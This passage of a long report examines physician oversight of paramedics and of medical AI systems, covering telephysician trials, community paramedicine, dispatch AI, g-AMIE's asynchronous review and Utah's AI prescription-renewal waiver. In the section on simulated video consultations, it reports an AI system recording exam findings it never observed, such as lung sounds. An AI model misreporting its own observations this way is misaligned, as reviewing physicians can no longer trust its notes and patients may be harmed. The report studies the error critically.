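A service also needs a rule for when the call fails. In Aachen, if the crew could not reach the remote physician for a treatment that required one, the law required a physician to come to the scene. That rule works in a city with physicians in emergency vehicles. Most American services have none to send, so under their protocols a crew that can't make contact may commonly give certain listed treatments, and must otherwise support the patient and drive to hospital. Karra, Rice and colleagues (2024) note in *Telemedical Direction to Optimize Resource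 Utilization in a Rural Emergency Medical Services* that rural crews' worries about video include connectivity and longer times on scene.

Crews may ask for advice more often when asking is easy. In a simulation with 24 teams and 72 transports of critically ill children, paramedics with a video system tried to reach a physician in 94% of transports, compared with 47% for paramedics with only the usual audio call. *Feasibility and acceptability of pediatric expert teleconsultation during critical ambulance transports* also reports that paramedics in the video group usually connected within two attempts and felt less frustrated, but the physicians had a higher workload. A real service would need staff for the extra calls, or the 20-minute waits that American crews described would get longer.

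### Remote and in-person physicians in hospital at home

Levine and colleagues tested whether a physician needs to be in the room. Between August 2019 and March 2020, they randomised 172 acutely ill hospital-at-home patients. A physician visited every patient in person on the first day. After that, 88 patients saw a physician daily in person, and 84 saw one daily by video with a nurse or paramedic beside them.

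The trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that remote care was not worse than in-person care by more than a margin chosen beforehand. After adjustment, there were 6.8 adverse events per 100 remote patients and 3.9 per 100 patients whom physicians saw in person, a difference of 2.8 (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 8.9).

The margin, however, was 10 events per 100 patients. Levine and colleagues chose it expecting about 9 events per 100 with ordinary care, but so few occurred that remote care could have more than tripled the rate and still passed. They acknowledge that the margin was large, and leave each programme to decide whether 2.8 extra events matter. The unadjusted rates match the falls and cases of delirium alone, five in the remote group and three in the other, although the definition of an adverse event included transfers back to hospital. Adding the transfers would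 give eight events against five. Four of the remote patients became delirious, compared with one of the others. These numbers are far too small to show that video caused any of these events, and the remote patients were on average nearly six years older.

Sixteen of the 84 remote patients (19%) needed more in-person visits from a physician, typically two or three each. These patients were more likely to speak Spanish, and the interpreter's telephone line wasn't integrated with the video, which probably made the sound worse. Others had poor sight or hearing, cognitive problems or an illness that was hard to assess from a distance. Levine and colleagues believe the remote group would have done worse without these visits, and conclude that every programme needs to be able to send a physician. The federal hospital-at-home programme doesn't require this after the first examination.

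Remote visits also moved work from the physician to the nurse or paramedic in the home, whose median visit lasted 46.5 minutes with a remote physician and 38 minutes with one present. A later trial, *Hospital-Level Care at Home for Adults Living in Rural Settings*, used a similar arrangement where travel is harder. Physicians examined patients in hospital and then saw them by video every day, with help from nurses at the American sites and paramedics at the Canadian one.

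### The German trial of ambulance telephysicians

The largest randomised test of live advice to ambulance crews took place in Aachen between August 2018 and September 2019. German services send a physician by car to many emergencies. Kowark and colleagues randomised 3,531 calls either to that arrangement or to an ambulance crew who could consult a physician remotely. The trial covered serious problems such as suspected stroke or heart attack, but excluded immediately life-threatening cases, such as cardiac arrest, which might need a physician at the scene.

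The main outcome was a set of complications, including severe drops in blood pressure and cardiac arrest within 24 hours, that an independent committee attributed to the type of care. One such complication occurred among 1,544 patients in the telephysician group and none among 1,676 in the other. The upper limit of the confidence interval is about five extra events per 1,000 patients. The analysis left out 220 patients from the telephysician group and 91 from the other, and paramedics' missing records account for some of that gap. Deaths before discharge from hospital were somewhat more common in the telephysician group (2.7% against 1.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

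The trial's only attributed complication occurred in a patient whose paramedics did not consult the remote physician. The patient had dangerously high blood pressure, which the guidelines said to treat, but the paramedics gave no treatment. The patient's heart stopped within a day because of bleeding in the brain.

Paramedics in the telephysician group handled 58% of cases without a physician, so the trial is mainly evidence that trained crews can decide when to call, and weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. When crews did call, the remote physicians took better histories than the physicians on scene. They recorded allergies for 89% of patients, compared with 61% for physicians on scene, and more of their patients had an ECG. But these patients were no longer a random sample, because paramedics had chosen which cases to refer. The remote physicians also had a checklist and were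 fully qualified anaesthetists with at least 500 emergency missions behind them, whereas a physician on scene could still be in training. Experience and checklists may explain more of the difference than working remotely does.

Hess and colleagues compared the diagnoses from the same trial. Remote and on-scene physicians agreed about equally often with the hospital's admission diagnosis. On-scene physicians agreed more often with the discharge diagnosis, but they also listed two diagnoses more often, which improved their chances because any match counted. For stroke, remote physicians agreed with the hospital in 71% of cases and on-scene physicians in 66%, which is no real difference.

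### Trials of community paramedicine

Community paramedics have had less success in controlled trials. The MIGHTy-Heart trial randomised 2,003 New Yorkers leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure. Half could request a paramedic visit with a live video link to an emergency physician, and the other half got a phone call from a care coordinator two or three days after discharge. ConsultantLive's *Mighty-Heart* reports that 204 patients in each group returned to hospital within 30 days (adjusted odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.16). Health status improved similarly in both groups, although the paramedic programme may have helped patients under 70.

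*Integrating Mobile Integrated Health Into Emergency Care for Heart Failure*, an analysis of the same trial, reports that only 414 of the 1,005 patients who could have had a visit received at least one. If those 414 patients had been at average risk and visits had cut their readmissions by a quarter, the overall odds ratio would have been about 0.87, well inside the trial's confidence interval. So MIGHTy-Heart shows that offering this service did no better than a phone call, but it can't show whether the consultations themselves were useful.

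In the Mayo Clinic trial, nearly all of the 119 patients in the paramedic group did get visits, about nine each, but over 30 days the group used emergency and hospital care as much as the 121 patients who received usual care. In *Community Paramedicine Program in Social Housing and Health Service Utilization*, Agarwal, Pirrie and colleagues (2024) studied 3,695 older residents of 30 Canadian buildings, some of which had paramedic clinics. Residents with and without access to a clinic went to emergency departments by ambulance at similar rates, but those with access saw primary care clinicians more often and were more likely to start drugs for high blood pressure.

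A non-randomised comparison gave a much more favourable result. In *Community Paramedicine Intervention Reduces Hospital Readmission and Emergency Department Utilization*, 35% of 78 patients visited by paramedics were readmitted within 120 days, compared with 64% of 78 controls. As in the matched studies of hospital at home, the two groups may have differed from the start, so the randomised trials deserve more weight.

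Readmission is also an imperfect measure of a second opinion, because good advice can increase it. A physician on a video link who spots early sepsis and sends the patient to hospital adds a readmission but may save the patient's life. None of these trials counted wrong decisions that a consultation prevented.

### AI that reads heart tracings and looks for strokes

For many years, ambulances have carried software that interprets ECGs. Its most urgent use is to detect ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a type of heart attack usually caused by a blocked artery and visible as a characteristic change in the tracing. If the crew or the software reports a STEMI, the hospital can prepare its catheterisation laboratory, where cardiologists reopen the artery, before the patient arrives.

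Tomczak, Gawinski and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, review ECG readings by ambulance crews, remote cardiologists and algorithms. Crews' readings vary a good deal, particularly when a patient has a pacemaker or an older heart problem that distorts the tracing. Algorithms find most STEMIs but also report ones that aren't there, which can send a team to the catheterization laboratory unnecessarily. A positive reading is more likely to be right when it comes from a remote specialist than from a crew working alone. Newer AI systems appear to reduce false alarms while still finding most real cases, but Tomczak and colleagues want prospective tests. European and American guidelines say that automated readings should support a clinician's decision, not replace it.

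In many studies, most of them observational, sending the ECG to a specialist shortened the time until doctors reopened the blocked artery. That benefit comes from a person who can read the tracing and open the catheterization laboratory, so it is not evidence that an algorithm alone would achieve the same.

Stroke recognition by AI is at an earlier stage. Leonardsen and colleagues interviewed 24 ambulance staff who had just tried a helmet that uses microwaves and AI to detect a stroke and tell a clot from a bleed. The distinction matters because drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed fatal. The patient has to lie still for about 45 seconds. Participants used the helmet on two simulated cases, so the study is evidence of their attitudes but not of the helmet's accuracy.

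All of them thought such a tool could be useful, mainly for patients with vague symptoms such as dizziness. Most said they would give its result less weight than any other information they had. They trusted a first look at the patient, then the symptoms, history and vital signs. The Swedish crews were especially doubtful about a negative result, and would still drive to hospital if the helmet found no stroke in someone who looked as if they were having one.

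That caution protects patients from a missed stroke, but it also removes one of the tool's main uses, keeping dizzy patients out of hospital when they don't need to be there. The physician on the telephone could treat the same result differently. A neurologist who already doubts the crew might take "no stroke" as confirmation of those doubts.

The American crews Bai and colleagues interviewed were keener on AI, though they were describing tools they did not yet have. They wanted prompts about conditions they might have overlooked, partly to avoid settling on one explanation too early. One paramedic said that checking a dose was less critical than working out the right treatment. Crews also wanted to use the tools by voice because their hands are busy. They worried about getting too many alerts and about crews relying too much on the system.

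### AI on the emergency line

The best test of whether AI changes an emergency decision comes from ambulance dispatch. Dispatchers have to recognise cardiac arrest from what the caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions. In Denmark, researchers used software to analyse emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When it flagged a call, they randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert or worked as usual.

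Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, summarise the results, which appeared in 2021.

| Measure | Software | Dispatchers as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests detected, all calls | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Alarms that were right | 17.8% | 55.8% |

| Measure, among flagged calls | With AI alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
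| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Caller received instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but none of the differences in the second table was statistically significant. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the software flagged, so the alert could add little. More than four in five alerts were wrong, which gives dispatchers good reason to keep asking questions before acting. A benefit of two or three percentage points may still be real, and would matter across a whole country, but the trial was too small to establish it.

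A retrospective Swedish evaluation found that software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. That lead helps only if the dispatcher acts on the alert when it appears, and the Danish dispatchers recognised arrests no sooner with alerts than without them.

A 2023 follow-up found that the Danish system missed about 15% of cardiac arrests, often because callers gave misleading descriptions, said the patient was breathing normally or struggled with the language, which are problems that also mislead people.

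The only other randomised trial that Lee and colleagues found, in a search up to August 2026, took place in Sweden. When there were too few ambulances for the patients waiting, staff who saw an AI risk score put the right patient first in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% without it. AI therefore changed decisions modestly, but the result only just reached statistical significance, and Lee and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias.

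Eleven of the 18 studies in their review built new models and tested them on old records. None of the 11 tested its model on independent data from elsewhere, or checked whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk had the outcome. One model put 60.8% of cases in the right category, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists. But it underestimated urgency slightly more often, in 8.1% of patients against 6.7%, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Language models barely feature in the review. In one study, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which of several requests should get the ambulance. Far stronger models now exist and would probably agree more often.

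### When two opinions are really one

An AI system's output can be a useful check on a paramedic or physician, although it isn't a second opinion in the strict sense. Its usefulness depends on how independent it is of the clinician's judgement. Two judgements are independent if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the other.

People's second opinions are often not independent either. Hess and colleagues point out that the ambulance physician's diagnosis may have influenced the hospital's admission diagnosis, so some of the agreement in their study could come from emergency doctors reading the ambulance notes. AI summaries can similarly influence a physician's opinion of every patient they see that day.

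Suppose that an AI system proposes 1,000 dose changes, of which 100 are wrong, and that, for simplicity, the reviewing physician approves every correct one. A physician who talks to the paramedic, watches the patient and looks at the original readings catches 80 of the 100 errors. Suppose instead that the physician sees only the AI's summary, and that 60 of the errors rest on a misunderstanding that the summary repeats, such as clothing counted as fluid. Those 60 look reasonable, so the physician can catch errors only among the other 40 and, at the same 80% rate, finds 32. If automation bias also lowers that rate to 50%, the physician finds 20.

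| Check on the AI's proposal | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Physician with patient and readings | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Physician with AI summary only | 32 | 68 | 7.0% |
| Same, with automation bias | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |

These numbers are invented. In each of the last three rows, the record would look the same, showing an AI proposal and a physician who agreed. In the last row, that agreement lowers the share of wrong doses only from 10% to about 8%, so anyone who assumed the two judgments were independent would trust the agreement far too much.

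Figures for automation bias in ambulances are hard to find. The trial results that Lee and colleagues summarise don't show how often a dispatcher believed a false alert, or stopped worrying because the software gave no alert. The Scandinavian interviews suggest that some crews would instead largely ignore the AI, though that might change once a tool had been right for six months.

An AI's view deserves weight as a separate judgement when the AI uses information that the clinician didn't supply and the clinician has reached a view without seeing the AI's. A program that analyses the raw ECG while the paramedic examines the patient nearly meets both conditions. A program that makes a diagnosis from the paramedic's notes mostly repeats the paramedic's assumptions, though it may still suggest a disease that the paramedic had forgotten.

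### Keeping the judgements apart

The simplest safeguard is for the physician to enter a dose, or at least "raise", "keep" or "lower", before seeing the AI's proposal. This prevents the proposal from becoming the starting point and records what the physician thought without it. The step takes perhaps half a minute, which is acceptable when adjusting a diuretic but too long when a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. It also can't work if the AI's alert prompted the call, since the physician then knows that the software has flagged a problem, though the service could still hide the proposed treatment. Many of the Scandinavian crews said they already assessed the patient before consulting the tool.

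Deciding first achieves little if the physician sees only the AI's summary, so the physician also needs the original data. This is routine for ECGs. The protocol *Aiding Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease and Congestive Heart Failure Ultrasound-Guided Management* describes a trial in Calgary that is extending the practice to ultrasound. Community paramedics scan patients' lungs and a large vein at home, and remote physicians interpret the images as they arrive. Original data use bandwidth and take up the physician's attention. They can also be wrong, as when the scale showed an extra 1.5 kilograms, so the physician needs the paramedic's account of how he took each measurement as well as the number.

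A service with few physicians might prefer to require a call only when the paramedic and the AI disagree. If paramedics objected to 45 of the 100 wrong proposals and 25 of the 900 right ones in the same set of 1,000, the physician would take 70 calls instead of 1,000. But the 55 wrong proposals that paramedics accepted would never reach a physician. The errors in the Danish system show how this can happen, since a caller who says that the patient is breathing normally can mislead both the dispatcher and the software.

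The disagreement rule also gives paramedics a reason to agree with the software, because objecting could mean 20 minutes on hold with a breathless patient. The rule therefore depends on a physician who answers quickly, as in Aachen, and on a safe default while the crew waits. For the woman with heart failure, that default would usually be her existing dose.

Some calls to the physician should be compulsory even when the paramedic and the AI agree. The case of the Aachen patient with untreated blood pressure supports fixed triggers, such as a reading above a set level or a decision to leave a high-risk patient at home. A service could also send the physician a small random sample of cases in which the paramedic and the AI agreed, to estimate how many shared mistakes it is missing. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that services record the AI's output,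 any override and the outcome of the decision-making. For a second opinion, the record should also show the order in which people formed their views, because a physician who saw the AI's answer before agreeing may not have provided an independent check.

None of the trials compared these safeguards. Until one does, a home programme could reasonably combine the first two, since its patients can usually wait a minute. The paramedic would examine the woman and say what he thinks she needs, the physician would look at her and her readings and choose a dose, and the software's proposal would appear only after that. Ridgeway and colleagues' interviews suggest that the programme should also allow time to discuss other problems. A Mayo paramedic said of patients referred for a single task that "behind one problem was three problems", and a physician who joins for four minutes to approve a dose is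 unlikely to hear about the other two. Four of the six paramedics surveyed rated the support they got from referring clinicians as low.

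## Physician sign-off after an AI consultation

In asynchronous review, a clinician checks a case after the consultation rather than during it. This appeals to services with few physicians, because an AI system can talk to patients at any hour and a physician can review the cases later. However, the reviewing physician has only what the record contains and cannot, for example, ask a patient with heart failure to step back on the scale, as a physician on a live call could.

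### How g-AMIE prepares a case

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, built around this kind of review. The system, called g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), may not give a patient individual medical advice, which covers any diagnosis and any recommended test, drug or other step. Only a physician can release that advice.

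The consultation takes place by text chat. The system collects the patient's symptoms, history and medicines, and once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. Then it summarises the case and asks whether anything is missing. In one test, an actor playing a woman with stomach pain replied that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds. This can be a sign of internal bleeding, and the system hadn't asked about it.

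A second AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individual advice, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply. The developers tested this agent on old conversations labelled by three medical students, and its results matched the final labels about 96% of the time. The students had agreed with one another only 80% of the time, so what counts as advice is partly a matter of opinion.

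After the chat, a third agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. The physician sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors in 60 scenarios. Only half involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the AI, the clinicians had to take a history by text, withhold individual advice, and write a note and a draft message.

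Twenty physicians with supervisory experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the consultation. Another 19 physicians independently rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
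| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The raters found no AI consultation that definitely contained individual advice, but they considered 10% doubtful. In one of these, the system suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

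Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates the clinicians it compared with the AI. Physicians learn to form and discuss a diagnosis as they take a history, but those in the study had no training in withholding a diagnosis or consulting by text. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the AI can produce a usable draft than that it would outperform a nurse practitioner at taking a history in an ordinary clinic.

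The acceptance rate includes messages that the reviewers changed, and in 45% of the AI's cases the reviewer saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message. Reviewers could only send a message or request a follow-up. In later interviews, they said they wanted to be able to telephone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. With those options, they might have accepted fewer messages.

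### What the saved time is worth

Reviewing an AI case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from physicians in an earlier AMIE study, because nobody in this study conducted a full consultation without review. Differences between the two groups of physicians or their cases could therefore explain some of the time saved.

If the figure is right, a review takes 0.6 times as long as a consultation, so a physician who could complete 12 text consultations in a day could review 20 cases instead. But some patients will still need a consultation after the review. If *f* is the share who do, and each of those consultations takes the usual time, the physician can handle 12 / (0.6 + *f*) cases a day.

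| Patients the physician must also consult | Cases completed in a day |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 6.7%, as in the g-AMIE study | 18 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 40% | 12 |

At the study's rate, one physician could do the work of one and a half. That would be a large gain for a clinic with a waiting list, but far too small to let one physician oversee AI care for a whole county. The gain disappears if the physician has to consult with 40% of the patients, which is plausible for a service whose patients are old and have several illnesses.

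Typing also makes a text consultation slow. A physician who normally talks to patients by telephone or video might save less than 40%, or nothing. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards found editing mentally demanding, and the AI's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. A physician could review more cases by reading less of each one, but the reviews would be less useful.

### When edits make the diagnosis worse

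The reviewing physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 (21.7%), and did neither in the other 43. The reviewers improved more of the human clinicians' diagnoses, 12 from the early-career physicians and 10 from the other clinicians.

This is partly because the AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to make a good answer worse. Reviewers also cut a lot of text from the AI's notes, including the reasons for its list of diagnoses. Some were editing for billing or for the next clinician, while the raters were judging the quality of care. Reviewers and raters both had a median of 12 years' experience, so a disagreement doesn't prove the reviewer wrong, although the raters had the scenario's correct answer.

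The diagnosis score also leaves out some of the reviewers' useful work. Their edits improved the AI's follow-up recommendations but tended to make its choice of tests worse. Reviewers often added an urgent test or a higher level of care. They also corrected false statements, which were about as common in the AI's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, the AI left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch that kind of mistake only by reading the transcript as well as the note.

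Even so, the independent raters judged that reviewers had not edited the AI's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no special training and didn't know what kind of clinic they were supposed to be working in. Both problems are fixable, but the effect of better AI is harder to deal with. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is far behind current models, and reviewers will have even fewer errors to fix if the AI's first draft is right more often.

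### A physician watching every conversation

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later tried AMIE with real patients, under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with the system from home or elsewhere up to five days beforehand. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients, presenting them as topics to raise at the appointment.

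A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress, if the AI's replies could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria. The physician did speak to a patient three times, to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct the AI's error of treating a past operation as upcoming.

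It is reassuring that none of the 100 conversations was stopped, but by the rule of three used earlier for the test calls, the true rate could still be about 3%. The clinic had also excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster model to reduce delays, so neither model was used in all 100 conversations.

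Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated the AI's and the clinic's plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinic's more practical and cost-effective. The clinic's staff could examine the patient and open the medical record, and they also had the AI's transcript, so they were not working independently of the AI.

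Live supervision saves no physician time because it requires one physician per patient. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at Alan, a French health company whose chatbot, Mo, answers patients directly. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This catches a bad answer sooner than an end-of-day review would, but a doctor must still be available.

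In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned after appointments in the clinic study, they reported having had no chance to read the AI's transcript or summary. Research staff had to email the documents, which caused delays. This did little harm in the study because the patients saw a clinician anyway, but it matters more in asynchronous review, where the physician checks the AI's work by reading the transcript. A service should therefore record whether the physician opened the transcript, as well as whether they approved the message.

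### AI in simulated video consultations

Video gives an AI system some of the information that text leaves out. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AI co-clinician, in which one agent talks to the patient while another plans the questions and examination. Ten resident physicians acted as patients in 20 scenarios chosen because sights and sounds mattered to the diagnosis. Of the 120 consultations, 30 were with experienced primary care physicians, 30 with AI co-clinician, and 60 with two other AI systems.

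The residents scored each consultation against a checklist for that scenario. Red flags are warning signs of a dangerous illness.

| Part of the consultation | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 92% | 92% |
| Communication and counselling | 92% | 75% |
| Treatment steps | 88% | 69% |
| Checking for red flags | 87% | 67% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% |

The AI watched a patient use an inhaler, noticed that the technique was wrong and coached them through a better one, which a text system can't do. But it also asked a patient to follow its finger, although it has no fingers, and in a depression scenario it failed to screen properly for self-harm. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have influenced their scores, but this is unlikely to fully explain such a large gap in examination and red flags.

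For a reviewing physician, the most troubling error is what Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion". The AI sometimes reported findings that would be expected in such a case but that it had never observed, including sounds heard through a stethoscope. A reviewer who reads that a patient's lungs are clear can't tell from the note that nobody listened to them. Shah and colleagues recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. The reviewer would then at least know which statements to question.

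The AI also sounded fluent and professional in consultations where it had missed something important. It came closer to the physicians in its general ratings for diagnosis and management than in its scores on red flags. A reviewer who judges a consultation by how well it reads could easily approve one with an important gap.

### What a check adds when the AI is more accurate

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that makes it harder to argue for human review. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests while several AI agents debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored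 80% and physicians scored 47%. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that, in another 2026 study in *Science*, an older OpenAI model also did better than physicians on diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized an earlier version of the Microsoft study for denying physicians access to textbooks and colleagues, which doctors normally rely on. The published study partly addresses this objection by allowing books and web searches. Park (2026), in *Better than a doctor*, a South Korean news report, gives the physicians' score without references as 22%, so these resources helped but still left them far behind the AI system. Park also reports the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes, in *Microsoft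 AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), notes that a simulation doesn't establish what would happen to patients.

Still, suppose the figures hold for some service, and a generalist reviews 100 of the AI's diagnoses, 83 right and 17 wrong. If the reviewer corrects the wrong ones at the physicians' success rate of 36%, that fixes about six. The reviewer then does more harm than good if they change more than six of the 83 correct diagnoses, or about 7%, to wrong ones. The g-AMIE reviewers did more harm than good, improving four diagnoses and making 13 worse. Human review of a more accurate system needs a better justification than the general idea that a second opinion helps.

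One justification for sign-off is accountability, which is also the best argument for licensing only people. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE around the requirement that a licensed professional remain responsible for individual medical decisions. But a signature doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate, and it is unfair to blame a physician for an error they had neither the time nor the information to find. Real liability could also eliminate the time savings, because physicians who could be sued might ask to see many more patients. The g-AMIE reviewers were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but they faced no risk of a lawsuit.

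Another argument is that physicians know things that aren't in the AI's record. This is true of a physician who examines the patient, knows the family or has read ten years of notes, and it probably helps to explain why the Boston clinic's plans were more practical. The argument is much weaker when the physician only reads a transcript, and the g-AMIE reviewers had only what the AI had collected. It therefore supports giving reviewers the medical record, an easy way to call the patient, and a report from whoever is in the home, but offers little support for sign-off from the AI's notes alone.

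The strongest reason for review is that the AI may make rare but serious errors. An average score counts a slightly incomplete list of diagnoses and a missed heart attack as one error each, but a patient would gladly accept several incomplete lists to avoid one missed heart attack. One of g-AMIE's notes, for example, didn't mention that the patient might need hospital admission. Reviewers who often recommend a higher level of care may be worth having even if their other edits make the diagnosis slightly worse.

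Nobody has measured how many serious errors reviewing physicians would catch, because studies of 60 scenarios or 100 patients are too small to contain many such errors. If one case in 1,000 contained a dangerous mistake and a physician reviewed 18 cases a day, the physician would see one about every 56 working days. After weeks of sound proposals, automation bias would make that case easy to approve. A service could measure the catch rate by slipping test cases with known errors into the physicians' reviews and counting how many they find.

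It could also give reviewers a narrower job than rewriting the whole note. They would look for missed red flags, dangerous drug combinations, recorded findings that nobody observed and patients who need to be seen that day. They would change the diagnosis only when they could point to a fact that the AI had missed or got wrong. That should prevent some of the harmful edits, though no study has tested it.

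### From actors to frail patients at home

Actors, like the nurses who made Hippocratic AI's test calls, describe symptoms more clearly than many patients can, and they stay until the end of the conversation, which real patients often don't. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 American adults who used an AI system in a phone app to prepare for a medical appointment. The participants finished only 58% of the conversations. No physician signed off the advice, so the study can't show how well review works, but it suggests that a reviewer in ordinary use would receive many incomplete histories. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations also didn't correlate significantly with the patients' own, so patients may not have found a conversation useful even if clinicians rated it highly.

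Those users were about 50 on average, and the Boston patients were also fairly young for their clinic. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study. Everyone had to have a laptop or desktop computer and speak English as their main language. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and illnesses. A 78-year-old woman with heart failure might not have taken part, and if she had, she would probably have been among the slowest.

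Text also leaves out important clinical signs. Shah and colleagues describe a patient with lung disease who never tells a chatbot how breathless they are, although a doctor on a video call would see it immediately. Their study doesn't settle how well an AI would handle such patients on video. Young doctors played the patients, and they could follow instructions precisely and describe symptoms in medical terms, whereas a frail patient may have a badly placed camera and nobody to hold the phone.

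The type of decision also differs. The g-AMIE scenarios mostly tested whether the system could identify a new problem, whereas a hospital-at-home team usually knows the diagnosis and has to decide whether to change the treatment. g-AMIE was weaker in this area. Its plans covered only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and raters scored treatments lower than any other part of the plan. It also often left the measurements section empty, although the actors had readings such as temperature and blood pressure to report. Such readings provide most of the information needed to assess a patient on a diuretic.

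Asynchronous review also takes too long for a home patient who is becoming breathless, though one with a mild rash can wait until evening for a physician to read the transcript. A system that withholds all individual advice until that review would need an exception for emergencies, so that it could immediately alert the team and tell the patient to call an ambulance.

Sign-off after the consultation is therefore easier to defend for routine follow-up than for acute care at home. The AI could take the woman's history before the morning visit, and the paramedic could add her blood pressure, the state of her legs and what she was wearing on the scale. That afternoon, a physician could approve a blood test or an appointment for the following week. For a decision on whether to double her diuretic that day, the physician should be on the call while the paramedic is still there.

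## Utah's staged reduction of physician review

When a physician must sign off on every AI consultation, the physician's time limits how many patients the AI can serve. Utah is testing whether it can reduce that sign-off in stages for one narrow task, prescription renewals. Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, began handling renewals there in January 2026. Patients use its website, usually with no clinician beside them. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this is the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system can legally take part in renewal decisions.

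### The legal waiver

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and authorized it to relax state rules for one company at a time if the agency regulating the field agrees. For Doctronic, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses health professionals.

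*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the division will not act against Doctronic for unlawful practice when its AI authorises a renewal within the agreed limits. The waiver covers only these renewals, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies, though the Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

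Another clause protects the licensed physician whose name appears on each renewal. The division will not discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as that physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with this clause. If the pilot reaches its later phases, the protection could cover renewals that no physician had read.

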